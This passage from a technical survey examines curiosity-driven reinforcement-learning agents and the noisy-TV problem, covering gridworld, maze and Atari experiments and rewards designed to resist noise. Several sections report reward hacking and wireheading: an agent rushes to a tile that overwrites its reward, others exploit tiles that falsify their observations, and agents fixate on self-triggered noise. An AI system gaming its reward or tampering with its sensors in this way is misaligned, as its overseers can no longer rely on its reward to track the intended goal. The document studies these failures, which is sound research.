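The agent chooses each action by simulating 600 possible futures, each six steps long. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs more simulations of actions that have looked promising so far. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times, usually for 200 steps, and scored the knowledge-seekers by the percentage of reachable tiles they had visited.

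Each agent used one of two sets of hypotheses. In the first, the agent knows the layout of the maze and the dispenser's odds, and is unsure only about which tile the dispenser is on, so there are at most 100 hypotheses. In the second, the agent also has to learn the layout, and it treats every tile separately, so finding one dispenser doesn't rule out others. The table gives the average score after 200 steps, plus or minus one standard deviation.

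| Agent | Known maze, one hidden dispenser | Unknown maze, independent tiles |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

### What each agent did after finding the dispenser

With the known maze, the agent learns where the dispenser is from a single payout, which eliminates every other hypothesis. The Square and Shannon agents then stay on the dispenser because it is the only thing left that they cannot predict. They still averaged 66% because the dispenser was in an out-of-the-way corner and they explored normally until they found it. They found it early in some runs and late in others, which accounts for the large standard deviations.

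The theory predicts this behaviour. Finding one dispenser among 100 tiles gives at most 6.6 bits of information, and nine steps on the dispenser give more surprise than that.

KL-KSA doesn't stay at the dispenser, but with the known maze it doesn't really keep exploring either. It has learned everything its hypotheses allow, so all its actions have zero value and the program breaks ties at random. Aslanides attributes the agent's lead over the other two at least partly to this random movement, which sometimes takes it onto new tiles. The lead over the Square agent is 11 points, a little over twice the standard error for 50 runs, so it is probably real, but it is weak evidence about the value of seeking information.

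The unknown maze is a better test, because KL-KSA still has plenty to learn after it finds the dispenser. On average, it had visited over 90% of the tiles after 100 steps and nearly 99% after 200. It led the Square agent by 12 points, more than ten times the standard error. In a run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, the agent found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. It was still gaining a little information from revisiting tiles, since each visit made it slightly more certain that they were empty.

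The hypotheses may explain why the Square and Shannon agents also explored more in the unknown maze. Once an agent knows that a tile isn't a wall, it gives even odds that the tile is a dispenser. It therefore expects 1 bit of surprise from the payout alone if it steps there, more than the 0.81 bits it expects from the real dispenser. After two visits without a payout, the agent still gives the tile a one in four chance of paying out next time, so the expected surprise is exactly 0.81 bits. The agent prefers the dispenser only once it has visited the nearby tiles several times. A 200-step run may therefore overstate how well these two agents explore. Surprise from the empty tiles fades with each visit, but the dispenser's does not, so in a long enough run the agents should end up at the dispenser.

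Aslanides also built a harsher test, "Hooked on noise", by putting a tile that emits random observations next to the agent's starting position. The tile had so many equally likely outputs that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents stopped at the tile and watched it for the rest of the run, while KL-KSA explored the maze as usual.

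In the known maze, the dispenser is the only source of both noise and reward, so an agent that seeks noise collects reward by accident. Aslanides found that the Square and Shannon agents even earned more reward than a reward-seeking agent with the same hypotheses and planner. This remains unexplained, because an ideal reward-seeker should do at least as well as any other agent with the same beliefs. Giving the reward-seeker 2,000 simulated futures per step made little difference. Aslanides considered a bug in the planner but thought it unlikely, because the agents' programs differ by only one line. The anomaly doesn't contradict the results on noise, but the same planner produced both.

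### Why the Shannon agent is hard to plan for

The gap between the Square and Shannon agents in the unknown maze, 87% against 73%, probably comes from the planner. Tree search has to decide which action to simulate next, and it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(a)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T(a)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(a)$ is the average total utility of the simulated futures that began with action $a$, and $m$ is the number of steps in each. $T$ is the number of futures simulated so far, $T(a)$ is the number that began with $a$, and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that the planner has rarely tried. To put the two terms on the same scale, the planner divides by the range of possible utilities, from the lowest, $\alpha$, to the highest, $\beta$.

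The Square agent's utility always lies between −1 and 0. If KL-KSA starts with equal weights, it cannot gain more information in one step than it lacked at the start. But the Shannon agent's utility has no upper limit, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary value for the bound $\beta$. If $\beta$ is too low, one very improbable observation in a simulated future can outweigh everything else. Aslanides chose 1,000 bits. An observation's utility would exceed this only if its probability were below about $10^{-301}$, which is close to the smallest positive number JavaScript can handle.

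This prevents the first problem but makes ordinary differences in surprise too small to have much effect on the planner. Suppose the planner is comparing staying on the dispenser with staying on a tile already known to be empty. For the Square agent, the dispenser is worth −0.625 per step and the empty tile −1, so the first term differs by 0.375. For the Shannon agent, the dispenser is worth 0.81 bits and the empty tile 0, but after division by 1,000 the difference is only 0.0008. If the planner has tried each of five actions 120 times and $C$ is 1, the second term is about 0.23. The Square agent's difference is large enough relative to this term for its planner to favour the better plan. The Shannon agent's is so small that its planner spreads its 600 simulations almost evenly, and most of them go to poor plans.

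Aslanides suspected this problem but did not establish it as the cause. Either way, a designer comparing surprise-seeking with information-seeking would do better to rely on the Square agent, because failures caused by a weak planner can be mistaken for a flaw in the reward.

### Tiles that change what the agent receives

A separate demonstration in the thesis concerns wireheading. One blue tile in the maze gives the agent access to its own sensors. Once the agent steps on it, every later reward reads as the largest whole number that JavaScript can safely represent, about $10^{16}$, compared with 100 from the dispenser. The reward-seeking agent searches for the dispenser as usual until the blue tile is within six steps, the limit of its planning. It then heads straight for the tile, and afterwards has no reason to prefer one action over another.

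Aslanides reports results with this tile only for the reward-seeking agent. Running a knowledge-seeking agent with it would not have tested self-generated surprise, because the tile makes the reward constant. A Shannon agent that understood the tile would lose its only lasting source of surprise by using it, and KL-KSA would lose the only evidence that distinguishes a dispenser from an empty tile. Both should avoid it, at least until KL-KSA has finished learning.

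*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) extended the software with tiles that come closer to a delusion box. One replaces everything the agent observes, so that the agent appears to be surrounded by reward dispensers wherever it goes. Another changes the function that turns the state of the world into observations, with the same effect. The experiments used mazes from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 tiles. The agents didn't always notice the opportunity, but they used it consistently when the planner looked far enough ahead.

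These agents also sought reward. A surprise-seeking agent would need to fake different observations, because it would soon learn to predict a view filled with dispensers that always give reward.

Other gridworlds leave the same gap. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a garden where the agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. Plants dry out with a 3% chance per step, but stepping into a bucket makes them all look watered. The paper connects this to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. It also raises the objection that the test may be unfair, since the agent can't know that the bucket only changes its view and doesn't, say, turn on a sprinkler. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same garden for agents built on language models, again with watering as the goal. Cohen and colleagues ran Inq, an agent that explores for information, in gridworlds, but they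 did so to compare its performance with that of other reward-seeking agents.

No published simulation appears to have given a curiosity-driven agent a true delusion box. The closest is the noisy tile in "Hooked on noise", which replaces the agent's usual observations with random ones only while the agent stands on it. The agent cannot choose what the tile shows, so the tile tests whether an agent will use an existing source of randomness, not whether it will rewrite its own observations.

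A small change to the software would bring the test closer to a delusion box. The designer could make the noisy tile's effect permanent, so that an agent that stepped on it would see random observations wherever it went afterwards. The theory predicts that the Shannon agent would go straight to the tile, and that KL-KSA would avoid it while it still had something to learn. In the known maze, however, KL-KSA would start wandering at random once it had found the dispenser, and could then step on the tile by accident.

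### Built-in knowledge and short plans

The simulations confirm that the difference between seeking surprise and seeking information persists even with a crude planner. They cannot show that an agent would learn to tell noise from ignorance by itself, because the designer had already built most of that distinction into the agent's hypotheses. When the maze is known, every hypothesis assigns the correct odds to the dispenser's payouts, so the agent never has to learn that they are random. Aslanides considered more general hypotheses but rejected them because the agent would learn too slowly for a demonstration.

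Listing every possible maze was impractical because a 6 × 6 grid with only walls and empty tiles already allows about 70 billion mazes, and KL-KSA's planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. When the maze is unknown, the program only approximates KL-KSA's information gain. It takes the probability that each tile is a dispenser, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and rewards the agent for reducing the entropy of the result.

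The true world is also always among the hypotheses, or very close to one of them. The simulations therefore never test the case in which KL-KSA can keep collecting information gain from a coin because none of its hypotheses describes the coin correctly. In another demonstration, Aslanides gave a reward-seeking agent a strong but false initial belief that the tiles next to it were traps, and the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run.

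The agents planned only six steps ahead, which limits the conclusions. This probably doesn't exaggerate the attraction of noise, since looking further ahead only makes an inexhaustible source of surprise more valuable. But an agent that ignores a tile seven steps away may not have considered it, so this is weak evidence that the agent would ignore the tile if it planned further ahead. The agents also couldn't build new sources of surprise, because they could only move or stand still. All 50 runs in the thesis used the same maze, so the standard deviations reflect luck in planning and payouts, not differences between mazes.

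Results can change when the agent has to learn its own model. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) trained an agent in gridworlds with Dreamer, a system whose neural networks learn to represent and predict the world. When the reward was information gain, the agent made varied observations but seldom reached the goal, because it fixated on walls that moved at random. KL-KSA should stop seeking out such walls once it has learned the probabilities of their movements. The Dreamer agent did not start with the hypothesis that the movements were random, and it could only estimate its information gain.

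## What surprise-seeking agents did when they could trigger unpredictable events

The agents in Aslanides's mazes started with a list of hypotheses that included the dispenser's exact odds. A neural network that learns from images starts with no such list, so any event it predicts badly can earn it a surprise reward. Since 2018, researchers have reported on several such agents that could trigger unpredictable events themselves. The researchers had included some sources of these events deliberately but had not expected others.

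### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues ran curiosity-driven agents in 54 environments, most of them video games, and didn't see any of the game-playing agents get stuck on noise. They still considered the problem serious, so they built an environment to produce it. They put a television in the nine-room maze described earlier, where the agent earns +1 for reaching a distant goal, and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel.

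The curiosity reward was the squared prediction error on compressed images:

$$r_t^{i} = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is the current image, $a_t$ is the action and $f$ is the prediction. The encoder $\phi$ compresses each image into a list of numbers, called features. Burda and colleagues tried two encoders in the maze. One was a network with fixed random weights. The other learned inverse-dynamics features, the kind mentioned earlier that help identify the action the agent took between two images.

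The television drastically slowed learning, but when the experiment ran long enough, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. How often this happened is hard to estimate, because the study's curves average only three runs unless otherwise noted. The curves also show the reward from the goal, not the time spent changing channels, so they measure only the distraction's effect on reward.

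Many retellings are more dramatic than the published result. Quartz ran the headline *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*. In *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) describe a thought experiment in which a surprise-seeking agent would eventually stay in front of a television forever. Their article also includes a clip of an agent stuck at a television. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* is closer to the published result and describes an agent that "sometimes gets trapped by its curiosity".

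The maze also differs from the thought experiment in having an outside reward. Suppose rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, the goal is 50 steps away, and the episode ends when the agent gets there. Walking to the goal is then worth $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. If each press of the channel button gives a bonus of $x$, pressing it forever is worth $100x$, which is better only if $x$ is above about 0.006. An agent with a smaller curiosity bonus should leave the television once it knows that the goal exists. The television can still delay that discovery for a long time, because the rooms along the way stop giving a bonus as they become familiar, while the button keeps giving one. This would fit what happened, although Burda and colleagues don't explain the recoveries.

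The pessimistic prediction holds for an ideal agent that gets no outside reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this for a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display switches off. In play mode, the display stays on and shows digits and colours that follow a known random rule, but the agent isn't told in advance whether the alarm will ring.

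The first observation carries 2 bits of surprise in either mode. Each later update of the display carries 1 bit in play mode and none in inspection mode, and the agent can hear the alarm in both. An agent that maximises surprise therefore chooses play mode, however heavily it discounts the future. If the alarm never rings, the agent can never find this out, because silence so far does not rule out a later ring. Viteri and colleagues find that a bonus for rarely seen observations leads to the same choice, provided the agent plans for at least 64 steps. They study only the best policy for each reward and set aside whether a learning agent would find it. The agents in the maze were learning agents, and some of them ended up at the goal.

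### Why the features gave no protection

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) introduced the inverse-dynamics encoder as part of a curiosity reward. The encoder was supposed to ignore anything that the agent doesn't control and that can't affect the agent. The paper's example is leaves moving in a breeze.

The encoder can ignore a television that changes channel by itself, just as it can ignore leaves moving in the wind, because neither helps it infer the agent's actions. But once the agent has a button that changes the channel, a new picture on the screen is strong evidence that the agent pressed it, so the encoder has to represent the television. Because the encoder processes each image separately, its features can reveal a channel change only if they differ between channels. The prediction network then has to forecast those features, and it can't, because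 the next channel is random.

To put numbers on this, take the television with eight equally likely channels and suppose that the encoder learns eight features, one per channel, with a 1 for the channel that is showing and 0 for the rest. The best possible forecast after a press is 1/8 for each feature. Its squared error is

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^2 + 7\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^2 = 0.875,$$

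and it stays at 0.875 for every press, no matter how long the network trains. If the agent leaves the button alone, the channel stays the same and the error falls to 0.

The problem arises because the agent controls when the television changes channel but not which channel comes next. Inverse-dynamics training selects for things whose timing depends on the agent, and this includes the channel changes. The random encoder did not exclude them either, because it was not trained to leave anything out.

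### Surprises that nobody planted

The agent with the inverse-dynamics encoder found another source of surprise in DMLab, a set of 3D mazes that researchers use as a standard test. Savinov and Lillicrap report that the agent, which was supposed to be searching a maze for a valuable item, spent much of its time tagging the walls with a laser-like gadget instead. DMLab provides this gadget in every task, whether or not the task calls for it, so they had not chosen it to trick the agent.

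Unlike the random channels, which no model could learn to predict, the marks on the wall were predictable in principle. According to Savinov and Lillicrap, however, predicting them took a deeper knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. The marks therefore kept surprising the agent and earning it reward, just as noise does. With a better predictor, the agent might have stopped earning this reward.

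The surprise-seeking agent explored poorly even without the gadget. In tests with no task reward, the experimenters scored agents on how much of the maze they covered. With the gadget, the surprise-seeking agent scored 72, against 191 for an agent with no curiosity reward. Without the gadget, the scores were 87 and 217, so the surprise-seeking agent did about as badly by comparison. From videos, the experimenters guessed that it was now lingering near walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the whole view. If so, it had replaced one way of producing prediction errors with another, just by turning and walking.

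In the next case, the randomness came from the testing procedure. Atari games are almost entirely deterministic, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced "sticky actions" to deal with this. Some of the time, the controller ignores the agent's latest choice and repeats the previous action. OpenAI's researchers used sticky actions when they tried several surprise rewards on Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player explores a 24-room building on each level. They had expected curiosity to drive the agent from room to room.

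Sticky actions meant that an agent at a doorway could not predict whether its next move would take it through. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, by Burda and three co-authors, describes an agent that settled into moving back and forth between two rooms. It could trigger an unpredictable event by walking up to a door.

Sticky actions apply everywhere in the game, which raises the question of why the agent went to a doorway to collect its surprise. The answer probably lies in the use of squared error. Suppose the agent's move fails with probability $p$, and that the features of the two possible next images are a distance $D$ apart. The best forecast lies between them, and its expected squared error is

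$$p(1-p)\,D^2.$$

In the middle of a room, a failed move leaves the character a few pixels from where it would have been. At a doorway, whether the move fails determines which room fills the screen. If $D$ is 20 times larger at the doorway, the reward is 400 times larger, even though the odds are the same. With a one in four chance of failure, the average surprise measured in bits would be 0.81 in both places. An agent that uses prediction error as a stand-in for surprisal will therefore favour the noise that changes most of its view.

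### Games in which surprise raised the score

Burda and colleagues' experiments with games are the main evidence that curious agents don't always get stuck on noise. With no outside reward, an agent using inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games, and an agent using random features did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game found 11 levels and some secret rooms, and defeated bosses. The agents could not have done this if they had spent their time on noise. The curious agent did worse than random play in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, which Burda and colleagues attributed to a poor match between curiosity and the score or to inefficient exploration.

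The researchers suggest that game designers deserve some of the credit, since a good game rewards skilled play with new sights. They found that their agents tended to avoid dying in games such as Breakout, because dying returned them to a familiar start. Quartz reported that an agent would sometimes die on purpose to see the Game Over screen. Both could be true, in different games or at different stages of training, since a Game Over screen is new only until the agent learns to predict it.

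Adding a curiosity reward to the game's own score gave better results than the score alone in four of five games with rare rewards, but the evidence is weak because each figure is an average of only three runs. In Venture, the average rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, which is what three runs would give if one scored about 1,250 and the others scored nothing. Burda and colleagues had not tuned the combination, and they say they don't observe a large difference. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021) reports that published comparisons in this area often differ in learning algorithm, amount of training or use of sticky actions, so it is often unclear whether the curiosity reward caused the improvement.

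Burda and colleagues had a curiosity-driven agent play both sides of Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball across the screen. One network controlled both paddles through separate outputs. The agent got no reward for winning, but it learned to keep the ball in play, and the rallies grew longer as training went on. Eventually they lasted so many steps that the Atari emulator began to cycle randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agent, which wrecked the policy.

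Nothing in the study suggests that the agent learned to play for the fault's randomly changing colours, although they are hard to predict and a surprise-seeking agent could in principle learn to seek them. The rallies had been getting longer well before any of them reached the fault, and once it appeared the agent's actions no longer had any effect. A simpler explanation is that each return of the ball leads to something slightly hard to predict, whereas a missed ball leads back to a familiar starting position. Against the game's built-in opponent, the agent also prolonged the game instead of trying to win it, and its episodes got longer while its score levelled off.

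The same tendency seems to have helped an agent in the game Bowling. OpenAI reports that a curious agent played better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. Its researchers think the agent was drawn to the scoreboard's flashing after a strike, which is difficult to predict. If they are right, the agent was seeking the flashing itself, and it looked skilled only because bowling well set it off. This complicates the finding that agents did not seek noise in the unmodified games, because Burda and colleagues judged the agents largely by their scores, and a noise-seeking agent can score well when good play triggers the noise.

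### Later experiments

Researchers have since used smaller environments, where they can measure more directly how strongly noise attracts agents. Bhaskara and Wang trained agents in a grid where some cells showed a new random pattern on every visit and others behaved predictably. The agent rewarded for raw prediction error, as in Schmidhuber's first design of 1991, failed completely. Its error on the random cells never fell, so it had no reason to train its model on the parts of the grid it could have learned. Unlike the agent in the nine-room maze, this one had no goal to find and no outside reward to draw it away from the noise, so its result is closer to the thought experiment.

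*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent that aims for a single goal with one that also receives a novelty bonus from random network distillation, a method that OpenAI designed to resist noise. Both were placed in a small set of rooms, one of which contained a television they could not influence. The agent with the bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room, even after it had found the goal. Yet its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

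An agent can evidently spend a lot of time at a television and still complete its task. Part of the difference in time may be unrelated to the television, because an agent with a novelty bonus wanders more in general. With the television on, it visited 91% of the possible states, while the agent without the bonus visited 36%. A fairer measure of the television's attraction would compare how long the same agent spends in the room with the television on and with it off.

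*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) trains agents to play Game Boy games with no outside reward, and its designers wanted the agents to trigger unfamiliar events. Part of the internal reward is for images unlike those the agent has seen before, but a new line of dialogue changes too little of the screen to earn much. The designers therefore added a separate reward for new text, which draws the agent towards starting conversations and opening menus. The agent triggers these events with ordinary button presses, just as the maze agent changed channels. But a game contains a limited amount of dialogue, and a line the agent has already read no longer counts as new. Between rounds of training, the designers also stop rewarding anything found in an earlier round.

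In all these cases, the agent used an existing source of surprise. The table shows what the agent did to get the surprise and whether an ideal learner with enough experience would still be unable to predict the result.

| Case | What set off the surprise | Unpredictable to an ideal learner? |
|---|---|---|
| Television in the nine-room maze | Pressing the channel button | Yes |
| Wall tagging in DMLab | Firing the gadget | No, in principle |
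| Montezuma's Revenge | Stepping towards a doorway | Yes |
| Random cells in a grid | Entering the cell | Yes |
| Pong rallies | Returning the ball | Probably not |
| Bowling scoreboard | Bowling a strike | Probably not |
| Game Boy dialogue | Talking to characters, opening menus | No, and the supply is limited |

Hou and colleagues distinguish noise that is simply present from noise that the agent triggers. This distinction is less sharp in these examples than in theory, because the random cells and the doorway did nothing until the agent arrived, but no special action was needed to switch them on. Any agent that can move can choose to go where unpredictable events happen.

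### Altering observations and building new sources

No published experiment up to late 2026 appears to show an agent learning to alter its own sensors to generate surprise. There is little evidence of tampering of any kind. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes empirical demonstrations of wireheading as limited. Most existing demonstrations involve agents with an ordinary reward, such as the one Aslanides gave a tile that let it rewrite its reward signal.

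The team that reported the wall-tagging result also ran the experiment on surprise that comes closest to a delusion box. They covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random pixels, and in one version the pixels changed only when the agent took a special action. The team called this a television, but it was fixed to the agent's view rather than placed in the maze, so the special action only changed part of what the agent saw. That makes it a delusion box, though a very limited one, because the agent could not choose what the pixels showed or use them to hide the rest of its view.

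In the harder of the mazes, the surprise-seeking agent scored 11.2 with a normal view, compared with 8.6 for an agent with no curiosity reward. Noise in the view eliminated this advantage. The surprise-seeking agent scored 5.7 against 6.1 when the agents had an action that refreshed the noise, and 6.0 against 8.7 when the noise changed by itself at every step. If the surprise-seeking agent had learned to refresh the noise for reward, curiosity should have lowered its score most when it had that action. Instead, curiosity lowered the score by 0.4 points with the action and by 2.7 without it. The scores don't show how often the agent used the action, so it remains unclear whether it was refreshing the noise on purpose.

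The agent without curiosity also lost points when it had the special action. An extra action that does nothing useful makes any task harder to learn, and so does an irrelevant picture. This added difficulty, rather than the attraction of surprise, may have caused some of the slowdown that Burda and colleagues saw in the nine-room maze. They could not separate the two effects because their agent without a curiosity reward never found the goal, even when there was no television.

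The agents in Metoyer's experiments of November 2026 had three internal needs, including a need to explore, which is close to curiosity. They normally relieved this need by seeing a view they had not yet seen in that episode, but the reset action relieved it without their seeing anything new. Almost none of the agents with this action learned to unlock the door and reach the goal. In a second task, fetching a ball from a locked room, none of the 20 agents with the action succeeded, while all 20 without it did.

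However, the trained agents pressed the reset on only a minority of steps. They pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs built up slowly and on 19% to 27% when needs built up faster, while an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14%. Their other choices were almost random too. Metoyer concludes that the learning algorithm failed to learn the task, not that it learned to tamper. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, all 20 agents solved the original task again. The reward in these experiments was also limited, because an agent can't relieve more need than it has. An agent rewarded for surprise would have a much stronger reason to keep pressing, because a random source can supply surprise without limit.

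Hardly anyone has given surprise-seeking agents the means to alter their sensors, so the lack of examples is not evidence that they would not do so. The learning algorithm receives images and rewards, with no information about whether an unpredictable image came from a screen in the maze or from a fault in the camera. If one of the maze agent's actions had filled its camera with static, the same training that taught it to change channels could have taught it to take that action. The television result is therefore also indirect evidence that agents would alter their sensors, at least for agents that discover rewards by trial and error.

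There seems to be no example of an agent building a new source of surprise. The agents that came closest made lasting changes to their surroundings. In Breakout, the agent in a sense produces its own novelty by knocking out bricks, and the agent in DMLab does something similar by marking the walls. But these changes don't keep producing surprises on their own. The agent has to act again for each new one, and in Breakout it eventually runs out of bricks.

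Most of these agents were in environments with no parts to build with. Even with parts, they would have been unlikely to build a device by chance. If an agent chooses at random among five actions, and building a working random-number machine takes ten correct actions in a row, it will succeed about once in ten million attempts. The odds improve if the agent can plan with a model of how the parts behave, or if the half-built machine is itself interesting to look at, because the agent is then rewarded at each stage.

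An experiment to test whether curiosity-driven agents build random-number machines would need a world with movable parts. It would also need a comparison group of agents that receive no curiosity reward, since agents might assemble a machine by accident. The experiment should continue after the first machine works, because an agent that builds one and moves on might only have been curious about the parts. The worrying result would be an agent that stays to watch the output or repairs the machine when it breaks.

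## Tests of curiosity rewards designed to resist noise

Researchers have tried several rewards to make a curious agent lose interest in noise. Some compare each observation with what the agent has already seen, some subtract an estimate of the noise, and others measure improvement in the agent's predictions or disagreement between several models. The hardest tests give the agent an action that triggers the noise.

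Hou and colleagues define the problem formally. They write the agent's next observation as

$$o' = g(s', a) + \epsilon,$$

where $s'$ is the new state of the world, $a$ is the action, $g$ is the part of the observation that these two determine, and $\epsilon$ is noise unrelated to how the world works. A reward has a noisy-TV problem if it confuses uncertainty about $g$, which learning can remove, with uncertainty caused by $\epsilon$. The definition covers both a television that is already on and one that the agent switches on.

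The definition doesn't cover every case in which an agent got stuck. In Montezuma's Revenge, sticky actions made it random which room the agent would be in next, so the randomness was in $s'$ and not in $\epsilon$. The definition also fits Hou and colleagues' tests imperfectly. In some of them, a random photograph replaces the observation instead of being added to it, so $\epsilon$ would have to cancel out $g$, which would make it depend on the state of the world.

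Bhaskara and Wang define noise more broadly, as the error that would remain after training. They accept that for a real network this includes anything the network is too small or too poorly trained to learn. By that standard, the laser marks on the walls of DMLab were noise for the agent that kept making them, even though a better model could have predicted them.

### Rewards for unfamiliar observations

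The team that reported the wall-tagging result designed a reward based on episodic memory. Their agent stores observations from the current episode. A separate network, trained on the agent's movements, predicts whether the agent could get from one observation to another in a few steps. The agent earns a bonus only for an observation that is many steps from everything in memory. Once the network has learned that the next television channel is always one press away, changing channels earns nothing.

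A weakness of this method is that the network has to learn to make the comparison, and it may be inaccurate on pictures it has never seen. Hou and colleagues tested a later reward of this kind, which measures the distance in steps to the nearest remembered observation. Their simplest test used handwritten digits and passive noise. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a randomly chosen picture of a digit from 2 to 9. Over 600 training steps and five seeds (repetitions with different random numbers), the memory-based reward stayed higher for the random pictures than for the repeated 0.

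Random network distillation replaces the memory with two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second trains to produce the same list, and the reward is its error:

$$r = \lVert \hat f(o) - f(o) \rVert^2.$$

The agent doesn't have to predict what comes next, so randomness in the order of events cannot keep the error high. On the eight-channel television, the reward should fade once the second network has seen each channel often enough. The reward could persist on a screen that never repeats a picture, because every picture is unfamiliar.

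Bhaskara and Wang tested curiosity rewards on a half-random grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit, without any special action. A model learns to predict the pattern from the cell's position, and the score is its average error on the left half after 35,000 steps. An untrained model scores about 7.1.

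The final error was 2.22 when random network distillation used the cell's position as its input and 6.84 when it used the pixels. In the pixel case, the agent had therefore learned almost nothing useful, and by the end it spent 1.3% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 52.8% in the position case. An agent that sees the world through a camera would be closer to the pixel case, because nobody gives it a noise-free description of where it is.

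An agent trained with random network distillation also stayed in a television room far longer than an agent that pursued a single goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* offers a likely reason. Training in effect rewards the single-goal agent for reaching places whose internal representation resembles the goal's, regardless of how surprising those places are. At first almost every place resembles the goal, but training reduces the resemblance along routes that didn't reach it, which pushes the agent to new places.

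That agent has a different weakness. When the experimenters gave one patch of a room the same internal representation as the goal, the agent often detoured into the patch, even in episodes when it later reached the real goal. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which forges the sight of its goal, would exploit this kind of resemblance. But the experimenters changed the representation themselves, so the test shows that the resemblance attracts the agent, not whether the agent would learn to forge it.

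A third approach is to learn features that exclude noise. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a network to recognise which later state belongs to the same trajectory as the current state and action. The agent gets a larger reward when the later state is far from the current one in the learned representation. Pixels that change at random on every step don't help the network identify the later state, so training doesn't encourage it to represent them.

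Mohamed and colleagues tested this in a 256 × 256 grid with a passive noisy region, and the agent visited every cell. They didn't run any other method there, so it is hard to tell how difficult the noise was to resist. Their argument also depends on the noise changing at every step. If a channel stays on until the agent presses the button again, the picture on the screen helps identify moments close together in time, so representing the television would help the network in training.

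### Subtracting the noise from the error

The most direct remedy is to keep prediction error as the reward and take away the part that noise causes. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* did this in 2022 with a network that has two outputs. One is a forecast of the next observation, and the other is the variance $\sigma^2$ that the network expects around the forecast. The reward is

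$$r = \lVert o - \hat o \rVert^2 - \lambda \sum_i \sigma_i^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the parts of the observation and $\lambda$ sets how much to subtract.

On the eight-channel television, the squared error of the best forecast stays at 0.875. Each channel has a variance of $\tfrac18 \times \tfrac78 = \tfrac{7}{64}$, so the total variance is also 0.875. With $\lambda = 1$, subtracting the variance from the error leaves a reward of zero. But the network has to learn the variance first, and while its estimate is only half the true value, each press still gives a reward of 0.44.

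Hou and colleagues measured this delay in the test with handwritten digits. The rewards for both kinds of picture took about 400 steps to reach zero. Until then the two rewards differed, and an agent free to choose would have preferred the random pictures for a while.

Bhaskara and Wang's own method, Curiosity-Critic, also subtracts an estimate, but estimates the error directly. After each observation, the world model takes one training step, and a second network called the critic learns to predict the error that remains. The reward is the world model's error before the training step minus the critic's prediction. Predicting the size of an error is easier than predicting 200 pixels, so the critic can learn faster than the world model. For the random cells, the correct prediction is $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5$, or about 7.07, and the critic's estimate came within 5% of that by step 400.

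The table compares the rewards over five seeds, with standard deviations. The last row uses the true noise level, which a real agent would not know.

| Reward | Final error on the learnable half | Time there in the last 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation on pixels | 6.84 ± 0.21 | 1.3% |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 ± 0.79 | 58.7% |
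| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 ± 0.40 | 32.2% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 ± 0.38 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on positions | 2.22 ± 0.11 | 52.8% |
| Error minus a running average for each cell | 1.91 ± 0.07 | 32.0% |
| Error minus the critic's prediction | 1.86 ± 0.08 | 70.9% |
| Error minus the true noise | 1.74 ± 0.06 | 95.3% |

The agent rewarded for one-step improvement did worse than one that wandered at random. Training on a random pattern slightly lowers the error on that same pattern, so this agent still earned reward from noise. Random wandering worked well here because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. It would do much worse in a maze.

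It is unclear why the better rewards worked. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit bonus's poor result to time spent in the random half, but the random walk spent more time there and ended with less than half the error. The agents in the fourth and seventh rows spent almost the same share of their late steps in the learnable half, yet their errors were 2.94 and 1.91. Forgetting is a possible explanation. The world model trains only on the latest observation, so the order in which an agent visits the cells may affect how much the model retains. The experiment didn't separate the effect of forgetting from that of noise.

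The critic is trained to predict the error after one training step. If it did so perfectly, the reward would on average equal the one-step improvement, which performed badly as a reward. The critic probably does better because it averages over many errors, whereas single errors vary erratically. A simple running average for each cell did nearly as well without a neural network, which supports this explanation.

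### Measuring progress on new observations

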